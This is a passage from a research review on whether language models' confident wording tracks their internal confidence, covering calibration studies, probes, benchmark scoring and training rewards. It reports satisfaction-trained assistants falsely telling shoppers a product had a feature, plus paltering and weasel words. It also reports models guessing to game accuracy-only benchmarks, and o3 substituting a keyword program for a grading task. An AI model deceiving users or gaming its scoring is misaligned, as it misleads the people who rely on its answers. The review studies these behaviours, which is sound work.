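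Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, questions whether stated confidence estimates correctness at all. Models answered questions and rated their confidence, then decided separately whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In nearly every test of four non-reasoning models, the ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right, and the pattern also appeared in four reasoning models. In Gemma, the internal signals for the decision and for correctness lay in nearly unrelated directions. Commitment to an answer and its correctness often coincide, because models declined more often when they were wrong, but stated confidence may reflect commitment more than correctness.

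### Reasoning and stated confidence

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary assistants built on the same four base models, each with about 32 billion parameters. They tested the models on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, and four sets drawn from difficult multiple-choice exams. Each model worked through the question, considered how sure it was, and chose one of ten confidence levels. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model was better calibrated on every measure.

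The improvement varied a good deal, as these examples show. Each cell lists the ordinary assistant's result first, then the reasoning model's.

| Models | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, R1-Distill-Qwen | TriviaQA | 72%, 73% | 0.129, 0.042 | 0.769, 0.782 |
| GLM-4, GLM-Z1 | TriviaQA | 81%, 82% | 0.084, 0.029 | 0.675, 0.777 |
| GLM-4, GLM-Z1 | NonambigQA | 64%, 57% | 0.246, 0.209 | 0.643, 0.721 |
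| EXAONE-3.5, EXAONE-Deep | NonambigQA | 51%, 45% | 0.302, 0.288 | 0.721, 0.743 |

On NonambigQA, both reasoning models in the table were less accurate but better calibrated, so their better calibration didn't come from knowing more answers.

To see when calibration improved, Yoon and colleagues stopped the reasoning at ten-percent intervals and asked for an answer and a confidence level each time. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily on almost every measure, while that of the ordinary assistants did not improve consistently.

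They also edited the written reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen and asked it for its confidence again. Removing the alternatives and changes of mind raised its ECE on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.161 and lowered its AUROC from 0.782 to 0.734, understandably, since this left a one-sided case for the answer. Removing hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" also raised ECE, to 0.109, but it raised AUROC to 0.837. The model became overconfident and mostly chose either 95% or 65%, yet it still tended to give the higher figure to its correct answers. The hedges seem to have kept its overall confidence down without being needed to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

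Ordinary assistants also improved when the prompt included three examples of this kind of reasoning. Forcing a reasoning model to continue by adding "Wait" didn't reliably help. Even the reasoning models seldom gave a confidence below 55%.

Later studies support this only partly. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds a stronger correlation between stated confidence and correctness in reasoning models, but overconfidence increased as its tasks got harder. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), confidence was often better calibrated after a model had solved a problem than before. On logic problems, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.341 before solving to 0.472 afterwards, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites a study by Lacombe and colleagues in which longer reasoning made calibration worse.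 *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes, as a possible explanation, that extended reasoning makes an answer more self-consistent and the model reports this consistency as confidence.

### What a probe can and cannot show

Much of the evidence for internal confidence comes from probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to predict something, such as whether an answer is correct, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain useful information, but not that the information is about the model's own knowledge or that the model uses it.

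The probe may have learned to detect features of the question rather than whether the model knows the answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes tests that mix easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training. A probe can score well on such a test by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The paper recommends comparing every probe with a classifier given only features of the question, such as its length, topic and year, a control that most studies omit.

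The signal may also reflect how hard a question is in general. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), a probe predicted a model's failures with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.72, but the failure rate of five other models on the same question predicted them better, at 0.86 to 0.93. Most of what the probe detected was therefore general difficulty. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar limit in 2022 when they compared two models with different training data. On questions that only one model could answer, each model's estimate of its chance of knowing the answer averaged only about six percentage points higher for the questions it could answer. Difficulty doesn't explain the whole signal, though. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) finds that some of it remains when a probe compares two answers to the same question.

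A probe may also detect familiarity. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates errors a model makes up from nothing from those based on strong but false associations in its training text. Internally, the errors from false associations resembled correct recall. This limits how far the evidence counts against the imitation view, because a model's internal states may show when it is guessing without distinguishing a popular error from a fact.

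A model's answer may not reflect even a good internal signal. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. An internal probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. Much of the same information was present in the scores the model gave to "YES" and "NO", but "YES" always scored higher. Counting an answer as "YES" only when its score led by a set margin raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

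A model that writes "demonstrates" in every paragraph could have the same fault. Its internal confidence might vary from claim to claim but never fall far enough to produce "suggests". If so, a fairly simple correction might make its wording more informative. But Villuri and colleagues also found that when models wrote their answers freely, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. A probe's good performance in that setting is therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

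### From a trivia answer to a synthesis of fifty papers

Nearly all these experiments used questions with short answers that a program could mark right or wrong. They also included a request for a confidence rating, which users who want a literature review don't normally make. In the Gemma experiments on trivia, the answers were a few tokens long and contained no hedges. The steering results therefore show that internal confidence can change a rating, but not that it determines the verbs a model uses in a paragraph.

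A synthesis also contains many claims, and confidence in each of them doesn't justify confidence in the whole. Suppose a conclusion depends on a model reading fifty papers correctly, and the model has a 95% chance of reading each one correctly. If the errors are independent, its chance of reading all fifty correctly is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. A model could be well calibrated about every paper and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

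Some scholarly claims are not simply true or false. For example, two careful reviewers might disagree about whether the evidence on school start times is "strong" or "moderate". *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that common probes sort statements into true and false and cannot represent a statement that is neither.

A model may be confident in a claim because the claim appeared often in its training data, even if the papers it has been given are weak. The rodeo example shows that confidence can rise when a source contains the answer, but weighing fifty sources that partly disagree is much harder. Kadavath and colleagues found that hints containing mistakes partly misled their model even on school mathematics problems.

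### What the view predicts

If internal confidence shapes scholarly prose, a model should hedge mostly on the claims where its confidence is lowest, even when nobody has asked about confidence. To test this, researchers could have a model write a review, estimate its confidence in each claim from how consistently it answers the same question when asked repeatedly, and compare those estimates with the review's wording. The match should hold even among claims that are equally difficult for other models, since otherwise the model may only be hedging on hard topics.

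A more direct test is to use steering to lower a model's internal confidence in a claim. If the model's prose reflects that confidence, "demonstrates" should become "suggests" while the claim stays the same. If steering changes the confidence rating the model gives on request but not its prose, the model has a usable sense of what it knows but doesn't use it when it writes.

The most useful test of this view would be one in which a claim's familiarity and the evidence for it conflict. Researchers could give a model fifty papers on a well-known claim and ask for a synthesis, then remove the ten strongest papers and ask again. A model that can judge the quality of its evidence should become less confident and hedge more. If its confidence and wording stay the same, it is probably responding to how often the claim appeared in its training data.

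## The view that training rewards confident prose

Some researchers accept that models have a useful internal signal of their own accuracy and blame training and testing for the confident prose. In their view, a model writes "demonstrates" about a doubtful claim because confident answers have scored higher than cautious ones. If they are right, developers could make the style more informative by changing what they reward.

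The argument combines two pressures. Tests favour an answer over "I don't know", and raters favour an assured answer over a tentative one.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students taking an exam that doesn't penalise wrong answers. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, a guess earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero.

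A penalty of $L$ points for each wrong answer changes this. A guess now earns $p - (1-p)L$ on average, which is more than zero only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing correctly on each of the other 40. One model guesses on those 40 and, on average, gets 70 of the 100 right and 30 wrong. The other abstains on them, so it gets 60 right and none wrong.

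| Penalty for a wrong answer | Chance of being right above which guessing pays | Score of the model that guesses | Score of the model that abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 75% | −20 | 60 |
| 9 | 90% | −200 | 60 |

The two models tie when the penalty is a third of a point, which puts the threshold at exactly 25%.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the result. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than its GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered nearly every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made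 far fewer errors.

The same paper tests a simple way to reduce errors. Four leading models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if they judged their two answers inconsistent. All four made fewer errors but gave fewer correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in each question, so that a model can guess when the penalty is low and abstain when it is high.

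The mathematics explains why a model answers when it is unsure, but not why its answers sound confident. A grader with an answer key can give "probably Paris" the same point as "Paris", so scoring accuracy alone doesn't reward dropping "probably". GPT-5-mini often abstains, which also shows that developers don't always follow the incentive to make models answer when unsure.

### What raters reward

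In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was correct. The three models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, but the readers' estimates reached only about 0.6.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers were more confident in an answer when the explanation began "I am sure" than when it began "I am not sure". Longer explanations also made them more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC on this task was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was.

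These readers weren't choosing between responses to train a model. But a rater who trusts long, assured answers and can't tell which ones are correct will probably prefer them, and a reward model trained on such choices will score them highly. Explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence would also help readers. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases with such a match, readers' estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately.

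Ulmer and colleagues review experiments in which confident speakers persuaded people at first but lost credibility once they proved wrong, while trust in speakers who hedged was more resilient. During training, a rater who scores a response and moves on to the next may never discover an error, so the ratings may not penalize unjustified confidence.

Models often stand in for human raters, and several studies have tested how wording affects their reviews of scientific papers. In *Style over Substance?*, Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident and a tentative version of each of 504 papers, with instructions to preserve the content. All six model reviewers favoured the confident version, giving it the higher score between 1.3 and 7 times as often as the tentative one. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer, 21.0% of papers passed the acceptance threshold only in their confident version and 2.8% only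 in their tentative version. Rewriting papers to resemble native or non-native English made little difference, so polish alone doesn't explain the preference.

Most of the effect seems to be a penalty for caution. All six reviewers scored the tentative versions lower than the original papers, but only two scored the confident versions higher. *When AI reviews science* (2026) similarly reports that tentative rewrites lost 0.39 points on average, while bold ones scored about the same as the originals.

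However, *Style over Substance?* added far more hedges to make the tentative versions than it could remove to make the confident ones. The originals had only 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, while the tentative versions had 13.6, about nine times as many. A reviewer might also reasonably take so many hedges as a sign that the researchers doubted their own results.

Other kinds of rewriting raise scores too. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) finds that rephrasing an abstract raised the soundness ratings that language models gave the paper, although rephrasing can't change a paper's soundness. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), a single automated rewrite raised scores by an average of 0.45 points across 60 papers, even though the rewrites added interpretations that the experiments didn't support. The models in both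 studies were acting as reviewers, not reward models, so the studies don't show that training passes on this bias, though it could.

### Before and after training on satisfaction

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, test the effect of training more directly by comparing models before and after training from human feedback. They start from Frankfurt's concept of bullshit and look for four kinds of text:

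- Empty rhetoric is fluent language that adds no substance, such as praise for a red car's "style, charm, and adventure".
- Paltering misleads with true statements, as when an adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risk.
- Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, as in "studies suggest our product may help".
- Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence.

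In the main experiment, an assistant helped a shopper who wanted a product with a particular feature. The assistant had private information showing that the cheapest product had the feature, showing that it didn't, or leaving it unclear. The researchers recorded how often the assistant said that the product had the feature, before and after training that rewarded users' immediate satisfaction. The results below are for Llama 3 8B.

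| Assistant's information about the feature | Said the product had it, before training | Said the product had it, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not known | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating. All four kinds of bullshit also became more common, from a 26.8% increase for weasel words to a 57.8% increase for paltering. On two other sets of tasks, the increases were about 4% to 10%.

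The increase in weasel words complicates the view that training rewards confident prose, because weasel words are hedges. The training seems to have encouraged the assistant to say whatever pleased the user, which was sometimes a false assurance and sometimes a vague qualifier.

Liang and colleagues also measure how closely a model's claims follow its internal confidence. Their Bullshit Index is

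$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to a statement being true, $y$ is 1 if the model claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false, and $r$ is the correlation between them. An index near 0 means that the claims closely follow the model's internal confidence, and an index near 1 means that they are almost unrelated to it. Training raised the index by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model hadn't become confused about the truth but had become less committed to reporting it.

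A rise in the index doesn't have to mean indifference, though. Suppose a model's values of $p$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it claims that a statement is true whenever $p$ is above 50%, its index is 0.13. If it lowers that threshold to 10%, its index is 0.48, even though its claims still depend entirely on $p$. Training may therefore have made the assistant more likely to say yes while its answers still depended on $p$. The table is consistent with this, since the trained assistant still claimed the feature more often when the product had it. A lower threshold would also be easier to correct than answers that no longer depended on $p$.

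These results come from small, older models trained for immediate satisfaction, whereas commercial developers may also reward accuracy and honesty. A model did most of the labelling, and people who labelled the same responses often disagreed with one another.

### Where stated confidence goes wrong inside a model

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that inflate its confidence ratings. They worked mainly with two instruction-tuned models of about 3 billion parameters, which answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one, left the rest of the text unchanged, and measured the model's preference for high ratings over low ones again. They concentrated on cases where this preference fell sharply, meaning that the model had favored high ratings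 more strongly for its wrong answer than for the correct one.

They then traced the connections that caused the difference. About 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, reproduced at least 70% of the effect, and removing them cut the model's preference for high ratings by 74 to 79%. Most of the important components were the same across question sets. Steering these components while the model rated its confidence reduced ECE on one question set from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen2.5 and from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama 3.2.

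The Llama result is weaker than it looks, because the Brier score was still 0.161. A model that was right a fifth of the time and gave every answer 20% confidence would do about as well on both measures. So the steering may have lowered nearly all the ratings without doing much to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied why stated confidence differs from accuracy in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They looked for directions in a model's activations, meaning weighted combinations of activations that vary with some property. In Qwen2.5 7B, one direction tracked how often the model answered a question correctly over 50 attempts, with a correlation of 0.80. A separate direction tracked its stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and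 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04. The model's activations contained a good estimate of its accuracy, but its stated confidence apparently drew on something else.

Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy signal to correct the ratings. For each mathematics question, they estimated the model's chance of answering correctly from its activations and steered its stated confidence toward that estimate. This reduced ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama 3.1, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral, and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen2.5. Because the correction differed from question to question, the improvement is better evidence of a usable hidden signal than one from a general lowering of confidence would be.

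This is weaker evidence that training from human feedback caused the problem. The two directions were already separate in the Qwen base model, so the mismatch existed before any later training. Instruction-tuned versions were more overconfident, and steering directions taken from the base models still worked on them. Later training may therefore have widened an existing gap. Zhao and colleagues studied only instruction-tuned models, so their results don't show when the circuits they found developed.

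Miao and Ungar found that when a prompt asked for both a confidence rating and a solution, the directions for stated confidence and accuracy became opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination". The prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and they recorded the activations before the model had written anything, so the result describes a model that has been asked to solve a problem but hasn't started. It doesn't contradict the evidence that models rate their confidence better after working through a problem.

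### Whether retraining helps

If rewards are the problem, better rewards should help. One option is to give a point for a correct answer and subtract the squared error of the stated confidence, as in the Brier score. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right and states a confidence of $q$, its average reward is

$$p - \left[(q - p)^2 + p(1 - p)\right]$$

The average reward is highest when $q = p$, meaning the model states its true chance of being right. For an answer with a 30% chance of being correct, the average reward is 0.09 if the model says 30% and -0.33 if it says 95%. Accuracy grading would give an average of 0.3 in both cases. The new reward still encourages correct answers, because the average reward at $q = p$ is $p^2$, which rises with $p$.

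Training can bring a model's stated confidence much closer to its accuracy. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that calibration training reduced the gap between Llama 3 8B's average confidence and its accuracy from 52.3 percentage points to 4.5 without making its answers worse. It mainly moved wrong answers out of the high-confidence range rather than just lowering every rating.

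*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) shows how such training can fail. In a preregistered study, Cacioli tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to report how reliably it could answer a question. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set its target confidence for that question, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid training on wrong answers, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions for which the model's most common answer was right.

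The attempt failed. On new questions, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, which is close to chance, and its accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points. The filter had removed nearly every training example with a low confidence target, so the model learned to state high confidence almost every time.

Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, which wasn't in the registered plan. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on randomly shuffled confidence targets stayed at 0.501. But the retrained model almost always gave its confidence as either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it rated at 5% and 77.1% of those it rated at 95%, so both ratings were still too extreme. It also answered 7.5 percentage points fewer questions correctly than the original model. The result is promising but exploratory, and it needs replication.

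The first failure also illustrates how a model could learn a confident style without anyone rewarding overconfidence on purpose. If the examples of good responses are nearly all confident, a model has little chance to learn when to hedge.

All these methods train confidence ratings on answers that someone can mark as right or wrong. To use them on a literature review, developers would need to judge whether each sentence claims more than its sources support, and raters find this difficult.

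### What the three views predict

The three views are partly compatible. A model could copy its style from papers, have a useful internal signal, and receive rewards for leaving out its doubts. The table shows what each view would predict if it were the main explanation.

| Test | The style is imitation | Models have a usable sense of what they know | Training rewards confident prose |
|---|---|---|---|
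| Compare wording with internal confidence and accuracy | Wording follows topic and genre, whatever the model's confidence | Hedges appear mostly where internal confidence is low and errors are common | Internal confidence varies, but the wording stays assured, especially after later training |
| Check summaries and citations against their sources | Claims drift toward what papers usually say, and citations look right whether or not they are | Unsupported claims carry more hedges, and the model can identify many of them | Overstatement is more common than understatement |
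| Change the evidence but keep the question | The familiar conclusion stays | The conclusion and its strength both follow the evidence | The conclusion may change, but it remains just as assured |
| Supply expert-looking material with no content | The model produces a fluent analysis | The model notices the problem or becomes less confident | Internal signals register the problem, but the model answers anyway unless training has rewarded declining |
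| Compare written reasoning with what produced the answer | The reasoning is a plausible account with no reliable link to the answer | The reasoning includes the main influences on the answer | The reasoning leaves out influences and doubts that would make it less convincing |
| Check papers, research ideas and proofs to the end | Polish doesn't predict which work survives | The model's own confidence helps to predict which work survives | Work is sounder where training rewarded checked results and weaker where it rewarded appearance |

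## Whether confident wording follows the model's confidence and its accuracy

To test whether a model hedges mostly on its weakest answers, researchers need to measure how confident each answer sounds and how confident the model is in it, and record whether it is correct.

### Measuring expressed and internal confidence

Researchers can measure expressed confidence by having people, or a language model in their place, rate how decisive a sentence is, meaning how likely its writer seems to think it is true. "The war ended in 1648" might score 1.0 and "The war probably ended in 1648" might score 0.7. Researchers can also ask the model being studied for a number, such as a confidence from 0 to 10, but studies of these numbers give only indirect evidence about its verbs and hedges.

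On multiple-choice questions, researchers can take internal confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters, rescaled to add up to 1. This works less well for an answer in free text, because no single token contains the answer and the average probability of the tokens partly measures how predictable the phrasing is. Researchers therefore often use the agreement among repeated answers instead. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, collect $K$ further responses, have a language model count the number $n$ that contradict the original sentence, and calculate

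$$c = 1 - \frac{n}{K}$$

If 5 of 20 further responses contradict the sentence, the model's internal confidence in it is 0.75. Semantic entropy, a related measure, groups repeated answers by meaning and is low when most of them mean the same thing.

### A score for faithful calibration

Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva introduced a common score for faithful calibration in 2024. It is called cMFG, for "conditional mean faithful generation". For an answer with one claim, decisiveness $d$ and internal confidence $c$, faithfulness is

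$$F = 1 - |d - c|$$

Suppose a model writes "probably", which readers rate at 0.7, and 12 of 20 repeated answers agree with the claim. Its internal confidence is 0.6, so the answer's faithfulness is 0.9.

A plain average of these values would overrate a model that is usually confident. If its internal confidence was 90% for 90 answers and 10% for another 10, it could word all 100 with complete certainty and still average 0.82. To prevent this, cMFG groups answers by internal confidence and gives each level equal weight. The table applies cMFG to three imaginary models, using five levels.

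| Model's wording | Faithfulness at internal confidence 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fully decisive (1.0) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Always middling (0.5) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| Follows internal confidence, but 0.1 too decisive | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

When a model's wording is always fully decisive, the faithfulness of each answer equals the model's internal confidence in it, and these values average 0.5. A model that always sounds completely unsure also scores 0.5, as does one that switches between the two extremes at random, so researchers take 0.5 to mean that wording is unrelated to internal confidence. But the middling model's wording is also unrelated to its internal confidence, and it scores 0.76. The baseline of 0.5 therefore suits models that rarely hedge. For a model that hedges often,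 a score of 0.7 might only reflect a habit of sounding moderately sure, and a correlation between wording and internal confidence is needed to rule that out.

### Weak agreement in thirty open models

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, measured such correlations in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The models completed ten tasks and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. Eight tasks had fixed answer options, such as judging whether a sentence was grammatical, spotting paraphrases and answering general knowledge questions. For these, the researchers compared the rating with the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For the two free-text tasks, they compared it with semantic entropy.

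Across questions, stated confidence was only weakly related to internal confidence, with an average correlation of 0.135. If both followed bell curves, then in a random pair of answers, the one with higher internal confidence would also have higher stated confidence about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The same study also contains a much higher correlation of 0.48, but it is misleading as a guide to which answers to trust. The researchers averaged each kind of confidence over all the questions in each combination of model, task and prompt, then correlated the averages. A model could assign its ratings at random within each task and still help to produce a high correlation if they averaged 9 out of 10 on an easy task and 7 on a hard one.

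The figure also mixes two groups of models. Instruction-tuned models tended to have higher stated and internal confidence than base models, so combining the groups produces a positive correlation. Height and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren for a similar reason, since older children are taller and know more words. When Zhang and colleagues separated the groups, the correlation fell to 0.26 for base models and to almost exactly zero for instruction-tuned ones.

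They also compared stated confidence with accuracy on the tasks with fixed options. The average calibration error (ECE) was 0.191 for base models and 0.287 for instruction-tuned models. Yet the instruction-tuned models' ratings followed internal confidence slightly more closely from question to question (a correlation of 0.172 against 0.118), though this difference could be due to chance. Later training seems to have inflated the ratings further without making them less informative, which fits the view that training rewards confidence. The comparison can't separate the effect of training on human feedback from the effects of the other steps that turn a base model into an assistant.

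Much of the problem was a lack of variation. Smaller base models often rated nearly everything 8 or 10, and such ratings can't identify weak answers however good the internal signal is. In larger instruction-tuned models, the internal probabilities also varied little because they were often close to 1. Some of the weak correlation may therefore come from the measure of internal confidence.

Changing the prompt mostly affected how high the models' confidence ratings were. Adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text before a question raised the ratings and weakened their link to the models' internal confidence. Telling models to base their ratings on their internal probabilities made no significant difference.

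A model's stated confidence can be useful even when it is a poor signal of accuracy. In a small additional test, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano answer each question 16 times and took the most common answer, which was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence from 0 to 10 raised this to 78.3%. Weighting can help without calibration, as long as the ratings tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

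### Whether "likely" keeps its meaning

A model might use hedges consistently but in its own way. If "perhaps" always accompanied an internal confidence of about 80%, readers would misunderstand it at first but could learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 sets of questions. They told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. For each phrase that a model used at least ten times, they calculated the model's average internal confidence in the sentences containing it. They treated the absence of a hedge as a separate phrase.

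They then used these averages to predict the model's internal confidence in new sentences with the same phrases. In the table, an error of 0.10 means the predictions were off by 10 percentage points on average. Spread is the standard deviation of the phrases' average confidences within a set of questions, divided by their mean. Rank agreement is 1 if the phrases are ranked in the same order of confidence in every set.

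| Model | Error, same set of questions | Error, different set | Spread between phrases | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The meaning of a phrase was fairly stable within one set of questions but varied more across sets. A reader who had learned how much confidence "likely" indicates in GPT-5's answers to one kind of question would be off by 26 points, on average, on another kind. In several models, including GPT-5, the same phrase went with higher internal confidence on the sets where the model was more accurate, so the confidence a phrase indicates seems to depend partly on the set of questions.

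Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, but this may be partly because its phrases hardly differed in the internal confidence they stood for. If that confidence averaged 80%, a spread of 0.08 would mean the phrases were typically only about 6 points from the average. When "possibly" and "almost certainly" stand for nearly the same confidence, a prediction can be accurate even if the choice of phrase contributes little to it.

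The high rank agreement in other models depended heavily on unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left these out, agreement fell from 0.86 to 0.39 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 in Qwen3 32B, but stayed at about 0.78 in the small Qwen3 1.7B. For most models, the presence of a hedge was more reliably informative than the choice of hedge. A reader of a model's literature review might reasonably take a hedge as a mild warning, but has little reason to read much into the difference between "may" and "suggests".

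Liu and Cohan also looked for the phrases with the largest gap between the model's internal confidence and the confidence people would read into them. In the examples they give, the gap was larger for phrases that accompanied high internal confidence. They suspect that models use these phrases automatically. The measure doesn't distinguish phrases that overstate the model's confidence from phrases that understate it, so some could be habitual hedges, such as "I think" before an answer the model gives every time.

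A prompt telling models that they had good access to their own uncertainty made the phrases less distinct, reducing the spread in Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.22 to 0.15. In earlier work, such prompts had brought models' wording closer to what human readers expect. A prompt can apparently improve the match with human usage while making the model's own expressions of doubt less precise.

### How readers in seven languages understand hedges

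Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, also studied how confident a model's answers seem to readers. They used GPT-5 mini to write answers with varying degrees of confidence in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Mandarin. Ten native speakers of each language read 80 of these answers. For each answer, they marked the lowest and highest chance of being correct that the AI seemed to give it. The ranges were wide, with an average width of between 22 percentage points in Italian and 29 in Hindi.

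Readers also differed by language. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the most doubtful answers than most other groups did, and Japanese speakers read less into the most confident ones. The Japanese annotators disagreed among themselves about double hedges such as "I can't assert it, but it may be a", which some took as near-zero confidence and others as moderate doubt. Many calibration studies assign each hedge a single number, which hides this variation.

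The researchers then tested 23 versions of open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each language. They converted each hedged answer into a range of probabilities by finding similar phrases that the annotators had rated. Token probabilities were the best calibrated measure of confidence, followed by agreement among ten repeated answers, then hedged wording, and finally stated percentages. The stated percentages tended to be multiples of five, and some were below 25%, even though a random guess among four options would be right 25% of the time. Calibration was best in English, although its lead over French wasn't statistically significant.

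The advantage of token probabilities disappeared when the researchers removed the answer options. In a smaller test with free-text answers, both measures were very poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.537 for token probabilities and 0.490 for hedged wording.

Terranova and colleagues contradict Zhang and colleagues on instruction tuning. They found that it worsened the calibration of models' internal confidence but consistently improved the calibration of the confidence models stated, both in words and in percentages. They attribute the improvement to better instruction following, since models had to state their confidence in a required format and base models follow instructions badly. Zhang and colleagues gave their base models two worked examples of the format, which may have largely made up for this weakness. The two studies also used different questions and mostly different generations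 of models. Whether instruction tuning worsens the calibration of stated confidence may therefore depend on how much help the base model gets, and neither result is a safe guide to how models word their prose when they aren't asked to state their confidence.

### Longer reasoning and the grading of climate claims

All these studies examine a model's confidence in its own answers. Writing a literature review also requires judging how strongly the evidence supports other people's claims. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) tested a similar skill in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, using reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC grades many statements in its reports as low, medium, high or very high confidence, based on the quality and quantity of the evidence and the agreement among experts. The researchers removed the grades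 from 300 statements and asked models to restore them.

Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right grade for 48.7% of the statements, where random guessing would give 25%. Three educated people without expertise in climate science averaged 36.2%, and a small, older model trained on thousands of other graded statements reached 53.7%. Nearly all the models graded too high on average, especially on claims the experts had graded low or medium.

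Instead of grading all 300 statements directly, OpenAI's o3 eventually wrote a short program that looked for certain words. It chose "high" for statements containing "very likely" and "medium" for those containing "suggest". The program was not a planned part of the test, but it was right 40.7% of the time. A simple list of words did better than chance, so the IPCC's wording does carry some information about the evidence.

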